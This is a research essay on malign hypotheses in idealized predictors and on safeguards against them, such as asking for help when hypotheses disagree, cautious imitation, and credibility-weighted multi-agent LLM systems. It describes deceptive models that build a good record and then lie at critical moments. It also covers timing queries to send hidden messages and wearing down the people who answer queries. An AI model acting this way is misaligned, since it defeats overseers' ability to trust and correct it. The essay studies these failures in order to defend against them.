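Another suggestion, from a discussion below Wyeth's post, is that a learner should refuse to be influenced, as one might refuse to give in to threats. But the learner doesn't receive a threat from anyone it can identify. The malign hypotheses are part of its beliefs about what will happen, and it needs those beliefs to choose any action.

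### Three repairs and their problems

A repair can help without eliminating malign programs, because each halving of the malign-to-true ratio reduces the error budget by about one bit.

Jessica Taylor's post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers three fixes. The first is *naturalized induction*, in which the predictor assumes from the start that it is a physical process somewhere in the universe. It would consider all the predictors that receive the same data and predict what they will see next. This makes the anthropic update part of the method, so the simulators lose their 120-bit advantage.

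Taylor objects that aliens could then build their own predictors and feed them the same data as ours, followed by whatever the aliens want us to believe. Discounting simulations would not help, because aliens with many galaxies could use real planets. Taylor calls these planets "zoos" and imagines tiny robots on them influencing what the person in the sealed room writes. With 999 zoos for each natural Earth, a naturalized predictor would give the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%. That probability would be correct, because most predictors in its position receive that message.

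Research has continued on predictors that are part of the universe they predict, though not mainly because of malign programs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study where AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, fails when it is part of its environment. They focus on a version that uses the universal distribution to predict its actions and observations together. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) places a Solomonoff prior on programs that describe whole universes, including the agent's own behaviour, and shows that the agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment are then always linked. Such a predictor models itself as part of the universe, but that alone doesn't answer Taylor's objection about zoos.

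The second repair, importance weighting, would give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe. It is close to Matolcsi's advice to consider expected value, and it would favour a natural Earth over any number of zoos that control almost nothing. But the designers would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If their measure of importance were wrong, aliens could give their zoos control of a worthless region that scores highly on it. Getting the measure right before one can make predictions seems very hard, and both Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic.

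A commenter on Taylor's post replies that nobody needs to design such a measure by hand, because an agent with the right goals would automatically care most about situations where it has the most influence. But the commenter acknowledges that if the agent learns its goals by watching a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can corrupt its goals too.

The third repair penalizes computation, as the *speed prior* does by giving slow programs less weight. Predicting a person in a room shouldn't require simulating the galaxies around a zoo, so the penalty should favour the local explanation. Taylor doubts that it would be enough, because a program could reason about zoos in the abstract and still be short and fast. It might estimate how likely Earth is to be a zoo, and what its keepers would want, without simulating any aliens.

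Another commenter asks how Taylor's abstract reasoner would know what message to output without simulating the aliens, and why it would ever outweigh a program that describes an ordinary Earth. The challenge is fair, because a rough guess about alien motives is unlikely to predict a particular message. The reasoner would have to predict ordinary data as accurately as the local explanation does, and then add a specific and useful lie, all within a limited running time. But a penalty on running time strong enough to exclude the reasoner might also exclude true programs that are slow.

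The commenter who worried about corrupted goals also proposes dividing the problem in two. The designers would first bring the true program's weight close to that of the malign ones. They could let hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code using few bits, so that the instruction "find the place where this code is running" is short. They could also supply models of physics that hypotheses can refer to just as briefly. In the table, a short reference to the code might remove most of the 200 bits that the true program needs to locate its data.

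The learner would then have to act safely while true and malign hypotheses both had appreciable weight. It could be cautious when their predictions differ and rely on them when they agree. They can't always disagree, because the malign hypotheses lose weight each time the learner sees a result they got wrong. In Vanessa Kosoy's query algorithm, for example, the learner asks a trusted source when its hypotheses disagree.

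## Asking for help when plausible hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian mixture averages its hypotheses, so a malign hypothesis with 99% of the weight largely determines the forecast. A learner can instead predict only when every hypothesis with enough weight makes the same prediction. Otherwise it makes a *query*, asking a trusted person or source for the answer. As long as the true hypothesis is among those it consults, the learner never makes a false prediction, however much weight the malign hypotheses have. A false prediction from a malign hypothesis only causes a query, and the answer refutes that hypothesis.

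Asking for help is useful in the case from the section on stakes where two hypotheses had identical records until the critical round. A learner that had to answer in that round risked at least half the stakes, but if it can ask instead, the only downside is the query itself. However, the number of queries can be enormous, and malign hypotheses have some control over when the learner makes them.

### Knowing what it knows

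*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out the standard version of this idea, called KWIK learning. An adversary poses questions one at a time. The learner must either answer to within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must be at most δ. The learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times, whatever questions the adversary picks.

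With finitely many hypotheses and no noise, a simple algorithm meets these conditions. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on the next question, the learner gives their answer. If they disagree, it asks for the correct answer and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong. The learner never errs, and because each query removes at least one hypothesis, it asks at most N − 1 times when it starts with N hypotheses.

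Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict which groups of patrons will fight. One patron is an instigator and another is a peacemaker whose presence prevents any fight, but the owner doesn't know who they are. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 queries, although the patrons can form more than a million groups.

The halving algorithm from the second section, which follows the majority, makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 hypotheses. A learner that predicts only when all plausible hypotheses agree makes no mistakes but may need 999 queries. For some problems the gap is exponential. If the unknown rule is that certain of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold, a learner that is allowed to guess can learn it with at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million queries.

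Allowing a few mistakes reduces the cost sharply. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) queries. For a million hypotheses, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Most queries needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

However, malign hypotheses may be able to determine in which round a permitted mistake occurs, and one mistake in the critical round may be enough to cause irreparable harm. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which a mistake incurs an infinite loss and abstaining a finite one, which is the right case for harm of this kind.

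Noise also increases the number of queries. The KWIK algorithm needs about 1,060 tosses to learn a coin's chance of heads to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. When the trusted source is a person whose choices vary, a learner can't discard a hypothesis after one wrong prediction, so it needs a version of agreement that works with probabilities.

### An imitator that underestimates

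Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, provide one for a learner that imitates a person, the *demonstrator*. Each hypothesis is a model that gives the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. The environment never restarts, so the learner can't crash a car in training and get a new one. Every round has four steps:

1. The learner computes the posterior weight of each model, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose in person.
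2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers set.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it makes a query and the demonstrator acts.

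Suppose three top models give one action probabilities of 60%, 65% and 70%, and give the only alternative the rest. The minimums are 60% and 30%, so the learner queries the remaining 10% of the time. If a malign model among the three instead gives 100% probability to a harmful action that the demonstrator would never take, every minimum is zero and the learner always queries.

While the true model is in the top set, the learner never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Malign models can still distort the result slightly. Suppose the demonstrator takes a risky action 1% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time, and a malign model agrees about the risky action but assigns the safe one zero probability. The learner then takes the risky action unaided 1% of the time and queries the demonstrator the other 99%. The demonstrator takes the risky action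 in 1% of those queries, so the total probability of the risky action is 1.99%. Malign models can at most double the probability of an action in one round, and in this example there is a 98% chance that the learner queries and the demonstrator takes the safe action, which refutes the malign model.

If the true model has prior weight w, the gambler's argument in the second section shows that it never drops out of the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to w/100 makes that probability at least 99%, but the designers have to estimate w.

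A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's forum post about the paper, shows what happens if α is too large. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally weighted models, and all but the true one would have the learner kill the demonstrator when it gets the chance. With α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 models fit in the top set, and the true one is almost certainly not among them, so the learner kills the demonstrator without asking for help. Later queries go unanswered, and the learner concludes that the demonstrator's policy is to do nothing. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set contains all the models, including the true one, which prevents the killing.

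Queries become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that if θ is the probability of a query in a round and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all rounds is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

This allows infinitely many queries. A learner that asked with probability 1/√t in round t would satisfy a bound of this kind. After a million rounds, it would have made about 2,000 queries and would be asking about once every thousand rounds. But with two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = w/100, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so it doesn't restrict querying at all for that many rounds. When α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows as the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness and suspect they could improve.

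Their simulation went much better. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom wants a particular random mix of four features, such as a Michelin star. The learner has 531,441 models of the agent and sets α to 10⁻¹⁴. Each run lasted 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the learner averaged 487 queries per run, and no client quit. It remained cautious throughout. After 1,000 rounds of one run, the leading model assigned one recommendation a 22% chance, but the learner made it unaided only 11% of the time because another top model assigned it 11%.

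The main theorem covers whole sequences of events and assumes that the environment reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If the demonstrator would never have caused some disaster, neither will the learner while the true model is in the top set. If the disaster would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability under the learner. This limit goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but extremely slowly, roughly as one over the cube of that probability's logarithm. With the numbers above, the limit is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one in 10 to the power of 1.6 million. The doubling argument gives a far tighter limit for a single round, but its factors multiply over many rounds.

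*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses the same cautious imitator to restrain a system that pursues reward. Designers can penalize such a system for giving an action much more probability than an imitator of people would. If the imitator overestimates how likely people are to do something harmful, the penalty is too small. The cautious imitator never overestimates this as long as the true model is in its top set, so the penalty is at least as large as it would be with the demonstrator's real probabilities. Because the imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, the designers must let the system decline to act.

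### N hypotheses and N decisions

In the comments on Cohen's post, Christiano describes a case in which any safe learner needs many queries. There are N hypotheses about a person, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, every bad hypothesis makes the same catastrophic prediction and only the true one disagrees. On each of the other decisions, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with all the rest and is wrong. The learner doesn't know which decision is the dangerous one.

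In each round, the learner sees one hypothesis disagree with all the rest. That hypothesis may be the true one, so the learner has to ask for help every time. If there are 1,000 hypotheses and the dangerous decision comes last, each earlier query removes just one bad hypothesis, and the learner asks 999 times.

With equal prior weights, w is 1/N, so the number of queries is about 1/w. A Bayesian mixture's regret bound is only the logarithm of 1/w. If w = 2⁻²⁰, the mixture can lose at most 20 bits more than the true hypothesis, while a learner that asks for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagree may need about a million queries. Christiano thinks the prior weight of the correct model of a human is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), so learning to predict a person this way could take more than 2^(10¹⁴) queries.

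Cohen accepts the example but doubts that real learning starts this way. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true hypothesis will probably have predicted something else. While that continues, each observation eliminates at least half of these rivals, and the true hypothesis gains weight quickly. The hard case begins only once the remaining rivals can all predict well and err on purpose, each at a different time. By then, the relevant quantity is the weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one.

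### Kosoy's threshold

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied to Christiano with an algorithm whose cost depends on that ratio. It assumes two outcomes, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that predict with certainty. The malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most m, and the true one has at least w. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below w at the start. In each round it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1, then follows this rule:

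- If one side leads by more than m, or the other side has no weight left, predict what the leading side predicts.
- Otherwise, query and discard the hypotheses that were wrong.

Suppose m is 10%. If hypotheses with 50% of the original weight predict rain and hypotheses with 35% predict a dry day, the lead of 15 points is more than malign hypotheses could have produced, so the learner predicts rain. If the split is 45% to 40%, malign hypotheses could have reversed the result, so the learner asks for help.

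The number of queries has two parts. While the surviving weight is much larger than m, a query happens only when the sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This can happen roughly log₂(1/m) times. Once the surviving weight is close to m, a query may remove only one hypothesis, but each has a weight of at least w, so there can be only about m/w more. The total is roughly

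log₂(1/m) + m/w

With m = 2⁻¹⁰ and w = 2⁻²⁰, the formula gives 10 + 1,024, or about a thousand queries, compared with the million that requiring full agreement may take. The learner needs fewer queries because it tolerates mistakes by benign hypotheses, and so no longer asks when they disagree among themselves and one side has a clear lead. In Christiano's hard case, nearly all the weight is malign, so m is close to 1 and the formula gives about 1/w again.

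With a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, the learner may need 10³⁰ queries. Someone who answered a billion per second would need 40 trillion years.

Kosoy's assumptions are open to question. One is that a predictor built from any set of benign hypotheses is safe, but Kosoy points out elsewhere in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. Another is that asking is never less safe than predicting. Christiano accepts the query count for deterministic people but expects about (m/w)² queries when people are partly random and malign hypotheses can shift probabilities slightly. For the example above, that means a million queries instead of a thousand.

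### Which ratio to expect

Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. One reason, covered in the previous section, is that simulators may need fewer bits to specify whose data they are predicting. Christiano also argues that if the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits are only one part in ten billion, and it would be surprising if the intended model and an effective malign one differed in length by less than that.

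Cohen's best guess is that the intended model is shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to work out the truth and then decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replies that a part can take more bits to specify than the whole, since a short program may compute a long program and then run it as a subroutine. If malign models describe people more briefly by reasoning about them, an honest model would need the same reasoning to be as short, and nobody has shown how to give it that reasoning.

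Cohen also points out that a single malign model with a billion times the weight of the true model requires only one query, because one answer refutes it. The number of queries becomes large only if there are many separate malign models. Christiano thinks there would be many. If one malign model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, adding every possible 100-bit string to it produces about 2¹⁰⁰ variants no longer than the intended model.

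Those variants require many queries only if they lie at different times. If a million malign models lie in the same round, one query removes them all. Cohen expects many to lie at the same time, because some moments are much better for treachery than others. The models could exhaust the people who answer queries by spreading out their lies, but a model that lies early and gets caught gains nothing from this. Cohen compares exhausting them to a public good, which everyone would like to have but nobody wants to provide.

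Christiano argues from the limited number of queries people can answer. Suppose they will answer a billion queries and there are a billion competent malign models. The learner can't query at all of the two billion best opportunities to cause harm, so it must leave a good one unguarded, and a competent model would find it. People should therefore expect to lose at least about as much as the billionth-best opportunity is worth.

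But the learner decides whether to query only after the models have committed to their predictions, Cohen says, and it queries whenever the top models disagree. A malign model that predicts falsely while the true model is in the top set always gets caught. It could wait for other models to get caught until tired operators raise α, but those models have no reason to go first. Another commenter suggests that malign models might cooperate by all imitating the true model until it drops out of the top set. Cohen replies that the true model never drops out if α is low enough.

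Cohen is right that the lies don't get through while people keep answering. Christiano's argument applies to any real operation with a limited budget, in which somebody eventually stops answering or raises the threshold. Whether the budget runs out depends on how many malign models lie at different moments, and neither Cohen nor Christiano has a way to calculate that number.

Kosoy suggests reducing the ratio by changing the prior. A hypothesis would consist of a short program for the laws of physics and a separate rule for reading data from the resulting universe. The prior would draw the reading rule at random from a large class of simple machines, so simulators would gain little from having a shorter rule. Christiano had considered something similar and worries that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thinks most flaws would affect true and malign hypotheses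 about equally, which would leave the ratio manageable.

### Demski's five objections

Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the whole approach the "consensus algorithm" and raises five objections to it.

The mildest objection is that consulting 100 hypotheses takes 100 times as much computation as consulting one. Cohen answers that finding the most probable hypothesis already requires comparing it with its rivals, so keeping the runners-up adds little computation. That is true of an ideal Bayesian learner, but it doesn't carry over easily to neural networks, which Demski's next objection also concerns. A hundred networks trained in the same way may all share the same fault, in which case their agreement proves little. The next section covers such ensembles.

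Demski also objects to the requirement that the true hypothesis be in the pool and never fall too far behind. In Demski's example, a learner models a woman called Sally, and no hypothesis describes her completely. A benign one accurately predicts her feelings about flowers, and a malign one accurately predicts her feelings about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the benign hypothesis can drop out of the top set, and the remaining hypotheses can coordinate on a deceptive prediction.

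Cohen replies that there should also be a malign hypothesis that knows about flowers and a benign one that knows about butter, so the risk still depends on the total weight of each kind. The theorem also covers the whole future, so the risk doesn't build up with each new topic. However, the theorem requires a true model, and Demski points out that without one, the ranking of the best hypotheses can keep changing forever, and no fixed α guarantees that a benign one stays in the set.

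The objection Demski considers decisive is that malign hypotheses control when the learner asks for help. They could choose moments when the answer will be poor or when asking is itself harmful. Demski's example is a self-driving car that asks for guidance just as it needs to swerve. Demski also worries that, because a query affects the world, a sufficiently clever hypothesis could time queries to send a message or set off a chain of events.

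Cohen replies that, in the car example, a learner that imitates a driver would have done whatever that driver does when called, so if the driver would crash, the learner would have crashed without asking. Demski notes that the learner is then imitating someone who has just put down a drink, when people would prefer an attentive driver. Cohen suggests warning the driver a few seconds ahead, so that the recorded action comes from someone already following the road. This adds false alarms and requires the learner to predict a possible disagreement.

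Kosoy's plan avoids the example because the learner would only help design a better successor, not drive a car. That work doesn't require an answer within a second, but a long pause could still put the learner at a disadvantage if less cautious systems were competing with it. Christiano asks whether many cautious systems might all stop to wait for help at the same moment.

Cohen argues that a malign hypothesis can trigger a query as a message only once, because the answer then removes it. If it can do so in any of a million rounds, the timing carries about 20 bits. Cohen doubts that anyone could end the world with 20 bits, while Demski assumes that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could exploit any output channel.

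A group of malign hypotheses can send more than twenty bits, which do seem too few to carry a plan. If 1,000 of them coordinate, they can choose 1,000 of the million rounds to query in, and the pattern can carry about 11,400 bits, or some 1,400 characters of text. Kosoy's algorithm allows about 1,000 queries in the example above. Cohen notes that any hypothesis outside the group could spoil the message by making a query, and suggests adding random queries with a chance of one in a million per round. That would add an average of one query over the million rounds, which is hardly enough to hide the pattern. Frequent random queries would hide it better, but people would have more queries to answer.

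Demski's last objection is that the learner may take uncomputably long to settle on the truth. A short program can predict correctly until some round whose number is far larger than anyone could calculate, and then predict falsely. People therefore can't keep the learner somewhere safe until all the false predictions are over. The query bounds limit how many times people will have to answer, but such programs can always affect when, so people have to be ready at any point in the learner's future.

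### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The algorithms so far ask for help when hypotheses disagree. A learner can also ask when its situation is unlike any it has asked about before. Plaut and colleagues use this idea instead of Bayesian inference, which is often too slow. Their learner tries to maximize its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

When the learner queries, a *mentor* acts and the learner sees the action. It never sees how close any action came to catastrophe. The key assumption is *local generalization*: if the mentor took an action in one situation, taking the same action in another raises the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The learner doesn't need to know L. The distance can be measured between abstract descriptions of the situations with n features.

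This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one is safe there doesn't help the learner choose in other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of up to 0.00005. A learner that makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Each error carries little risk, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all the rounds is only about one in 80,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove in general that if the share of rounds with queries goes to zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe goes to 1.

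They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. The class can have finite *Littlestone dimension*, a measure of how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. It can instead have finite *VC dimension*, a weaker measure of richness, provided the adversary can't concentrate too much probability on any small set of situations. The algorithm picks a policy using a version of multiplicative weights, and updates the weights on occasional random queries. If the chosen action is one the mentor has never taken in a sufficiently similar situation, the learner asks instead of acting.

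The weights limit how many times the learner departs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the harm each time. Over T rounds, the chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms and constants. Ignoring those factors, the rates for a million rounds are:

| Features (n) | Added chance of catastrophe | Queries |
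|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

Both eventually converge to the desired limits, but with ten features, halving the added risk takes about two million times as many rounds. The running time also grows with the number of policies the learner has to track.

The check would protect against a malign policy even if that policy held nearly all the weight. It would send the policy's harmful advice to the mentor unless the mentor had done the same thing in a similar situation, in which case local generalization implies that the action is nearly safe. The protection is weak when a critical moment looks ordinary. If an action that was right yesterday is fatal today and the two situations have almost the same description, L is so large that the bound is useless.

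Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could also gain high reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects. Their 2025 follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives an algorithm for that case. The algorithm's regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than T.

### Trusting the most worried theory

Sometimes a system must decide whether to block an action when nobody is available to ask. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' estimates of the probability of harm may be far too low if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, but relying on it would let even an absurd theory block an action. To account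 for plausibility, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it gives, then use the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product.

Suppose a theory with 90% of the weight gives an action a 0.5% chance of harm, one with 2% of the weight gives it an 80% chance, and the rest give it no chance. The second theory has the larger product of weight and harm probability (0.016 versus 0.0045), so the cautious estimate is 80%, while the ordinary average is about 2%. A system that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action under the average but block it under the cautious estimate.

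The guarantee takes effect once the true theory has the highest posterior weight. From then on, the chosen theory has no more weight than the true one but at least as large a product of weight and estimated harm, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high. Until then, the method can fail. If the true theory has 0.1% of the weight and predicts certain harm, its product is only 0.001. If no other theory predicts serious harm, the method chooses the theory with 90% of the weight, which estimates the chance of harm at 0.5%.

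When the data are independent draws from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually gets the most weight and keeps it, provided it is in the pool and no other theory gives exactly the same distribution. They don't say how long this takes. The assumption also rules out the malign hypothesis's main strategy, changing its forecasts at a chosen moment, because each theory must make the same forecasts in every round.

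For other data, the bounds hold only with some probability, and a higher probability generally means a looser bound. For example, by the gambler's argument, if the true theory starts with a weight of one in a thousand, there is a 99% chance that its weight never falls below one in 100,000. As long as it doesn't, the highest estimate of harm among all theories with at least that much weight is a safe upper limit, no matter when malign theories make false predictions.

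Under this limit, a malign theory can't make a dangerous action look safe, but it needs only a hundred-thousandth of the weight to make a safe action look dangerous. If the system always blocks the action, no result can refute the warning. The false threats in AIXI's dogmatic prior worked the same way, but such threats need far less weight here because the threshold is so low. A person who could answer queries about blocked actions might expose some false warnings. Bengio and colleagues also mention that an agent could tamper with the record of harm so that the data show no harm when some has occurred. They leave open how to represent harm and how to estimate the required probabilities well enough for a working system.

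## Whether the guarantees apply to trained neural networks

The learners in the earlier sections store a list of experts or hypotheses and a weight for each. A trained neural network instead consists of *parameters*, often billions of numbers, which *gradient descent* changes in small steps to lower the loss on training data. A regret bound applies to the network only if something in it corresponds to the experts, something else corresponds to their weights, and those weights respond to losses as the proof requires.

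| Possible experts | Their weights | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models that a program combines | Numbers the program stores | Proved, if the program scores each model correctly and uses a suitable update rule |
| All possible parameter settings of one network | Posterior probabilities | Proved for exact Bayesian updating, at best plausible for gradient descent |
| Subagents supposed to exist inside one trained network | Unknown | Absent |

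### Separate models with stored weights

Suppose a program asks ten language models the same questions, takes a weighted average of their probabilities, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it learns a correct answer. Its total log loss exceeds that of the best model by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, because the proof works for any kind of expert. The attacks from earlier sections also work, so a model can earn weight on easy questions and use it to skew the average on an important one.

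Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) reach the same mathematics through betting in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. In a simplified version of their system, each model reports honestly and stakes all its accumulated winnings on its forecast. The stakes then update according to multiplicative weights, and the combined forecast is a Bayesian mixture.

The main proposal lets each model choose a new stake for every question. A model's payout is its stake times the difference between its score and a baseline set by the other models, minus a penalty proportional to the square of the stake. Honest forecasts maximize the expected payout whatever the other models do, and the best stake is proportional to how much the model expects to beat the baseline. On question-answering and forecasting benchmarks, the method matched systems that learn the weights centrally.

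The incentives work only on models that act to maximize their payouts. Suppose the penalty is half the squared stake, and an honest model that expects to beat the baseline by 0.2 stakes 0.2. A malign model could stake 2 on a falsehood and get 91% of the weight on that question. If its score is 0.8 below the baseline, it loses 3.6 units of payout, but that may not deter it. Because the payout rule sets no upper limit on stakes, the malign model can do this without first building a good record.

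### Experiments with hostile members

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system that learns the weights from feedback. Each team has five language-model agents, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors. Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. After each question, the system multiplies each agent's score by 1 + η × contribution × reward, where the reward is between −1 and 1 and measures the quality of the team's answer. In most experiments, another language model estimates how much each agent contributed. With η = 0.1, an agent responsible for 60% of an answer with a reward of −1 keeps 94% of its score.

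On a set of school mathematics problems, the scores raised the accuracy of teams of small Llama agents from 23% to 43% when the agents passed messages along a chain. In another test, accuracy stayed within about two points of 31% with one to four hostile agents out of five, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. But majority voting did better than the scores on the school mathematics problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating each agent's contribution to complex reasoning, which sometimes gave hostile agents too much weight. With Mistral agents in a chain, the scores lowered accuracy on open research questions by seven points.

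The update resembles multiplicative weights, but the regret proof requires each agent's own loss, and the system instead uses the team's reward and a judge's estimate. An agent that was right but didn't influence the answer gets no credit. Accuracy also depends on the judge's quality. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as judge, their best team's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. They acknowledge that their adversaries followed simple instructions and that real ones may be harder to detect.

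*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that first build a reputation and then attack. One attack begins once the agents are trusted and continues on every later question. In another, only some of the trusted agents lie at a time. In the paper's example, a geometry problem, seven honest agents give the right answer and three trusted, malicious agents give the same wrong answer. A vote weighted by reputation picks the wrong answer if the three outweigh the seven, which happens when each malicious agent has more than 2⅓ times the weight of an honest one.

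MiniRep therefore checks the current answers as well as the agents' records. It compares the answers with one another, has a small language model judge whether each is correct, and looks for signs of manipulation. An agent whose current answer looks suspicious loses influence even if its record is excellent. MiniRep also caps the combined influence of agents built on the same model, since their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

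On competition mathematics, MiniRep answered 66.75% of questions correctly without attacks and 61.95% on average with them, compared with 54.37% under attack for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. These results suggest that checking each answer can stop some well-timed lies that a regret bound would allow. But the check works only if an error is recognizable when the agent makes it, and a false forecast about next year may not be. MiniRep also updates reputations using its own estimates of quality rather than the correct answers, so a false answer that passes the check can improve an agent's reputation. The bounds for falsified scores in an earlier section would apply only if there were a limit on how often this happens.

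Other systems don't learn weights. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies a *mixture of agents*, in which three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model reads the second set and replies. On a benchmark of general questions, this arrangement raised the final model's win rate against a reference model from 38.1% to 49.2%. Making one of the second three models deceptive lowered it to 37.9%.

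In the most severe test, the questions were about a long passage that the final model couldn't see and the other agents saw only in parts. Honest agents brought accuracy to 92.8%, and one agent arguing for a wrong answer cut it to 44.3%. In an equally weighted average of three forecasts, one liar can raise the absolute loss by at most a third. That limit doesn't apply to a persuasive liar in this test, because the final model reads arguments instead of averaging forecasts.

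The best defence in that test brought accuracy back to 82%. It converts the second layer's three answers to numerical representations, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It doesn't use past performance, so agents can't gain influence by building a good record. But it relies on an honest majority, so two liars who agreed could get the honest answer discarded.

An agent's confidence is a worse basis for weighting it than its track record. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) compares its own method, SAC, with CP-WBFT, which weights agents by their measured confidence. On commonsense questions with hostile agents present, CP-WBFT's robustness score was between −32.4% and −54.7%, where zero means no degradation, while SAC's was never below −2.8%. An expert that lied confidently had a similar advantage when the learner averaged log odds.

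Language models can often tell from past interactions which of their peers is reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most of the models tested picked the most reliable of four peers over 90% of the time on one benchmark. On a harder one, two small models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But a model that can identify a reliable peer may not act on that information. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents playing repeated negotiation games identified a hidden adversary within a few games, yet without further guidance this didn't significantly improve their results. The regret proof assumes that a lower weight automatically means less influence, which isn't guaranteed when a language model only reads a trust score.

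### A posterior over every parameter setting

A single network can also have a regret bound if the learner treats every setting of its parameters as a hypothesis. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) proves such a bound for a network that predicts yes-or-no labels, such as whether a picture shows a dog. The learner starts with probability spread evenly over a box of parameter settings, updates by Bayes' rule after each label, and averages the predictions of all the settings. Bushnaq also proves a similar bound for programs with limited length, memory and running time.

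Let θ be any setting in the box, for example one that predicts well. Its *near-copies* are the settings whose log probabilities, in bits, differ from θ's by at most ε for every possible input and label. If near-copies fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the box, the bound over N predictions is

learner's total log loss ≤ θ's total log loss + C + Nε

The proof follows the one for an ordinary Bayesian mixture, but keeps all the near-copies of θ instead of a single hypothesis. Each near-copy gives every label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability θ does, so it gives all N labels together at least 2^(−Nε) times θ's probability. Near-copies fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the box, so the learner's probability for all N labels is at least 2^(−C−Nε) times θ's. Taking the negative logarithm gives the bound.

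Suppose C is 1,000 bits and ε is 0.001. The learner then loses at most 1,100 bits more than θ over 100,000 predictions. A smaller ε reduces the last term but leaves fewer near-copies, which raises C. The tolerance is necessary because parameters are real numbers, and specifying one exactly could take infinitely many bits.

C depends on how many parameters have to be right and how precisely. If 100 parameters must each lie within a particular hundredth of their range and the rest don't matter, C is 664 bits, even for a network with a billion parameters. If a million parameters must be set that precisely, C is 6.6 million bits. Assigning equal probability to all settings therefore favours functions that many settings implement, much as the universal prior favours short programs.

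### Data unlike the training data

*Singular learning theory*, the usual mathematical account of Bayesian learning in networks, assumes that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so it gives little basis for predicting how a network trained on outdoor pictures of animals will classify indoor ones. Bushnaq's proof assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. Near-copies must match θ on every possible input, so they still match it when the pictures change from outdoor to indoor.

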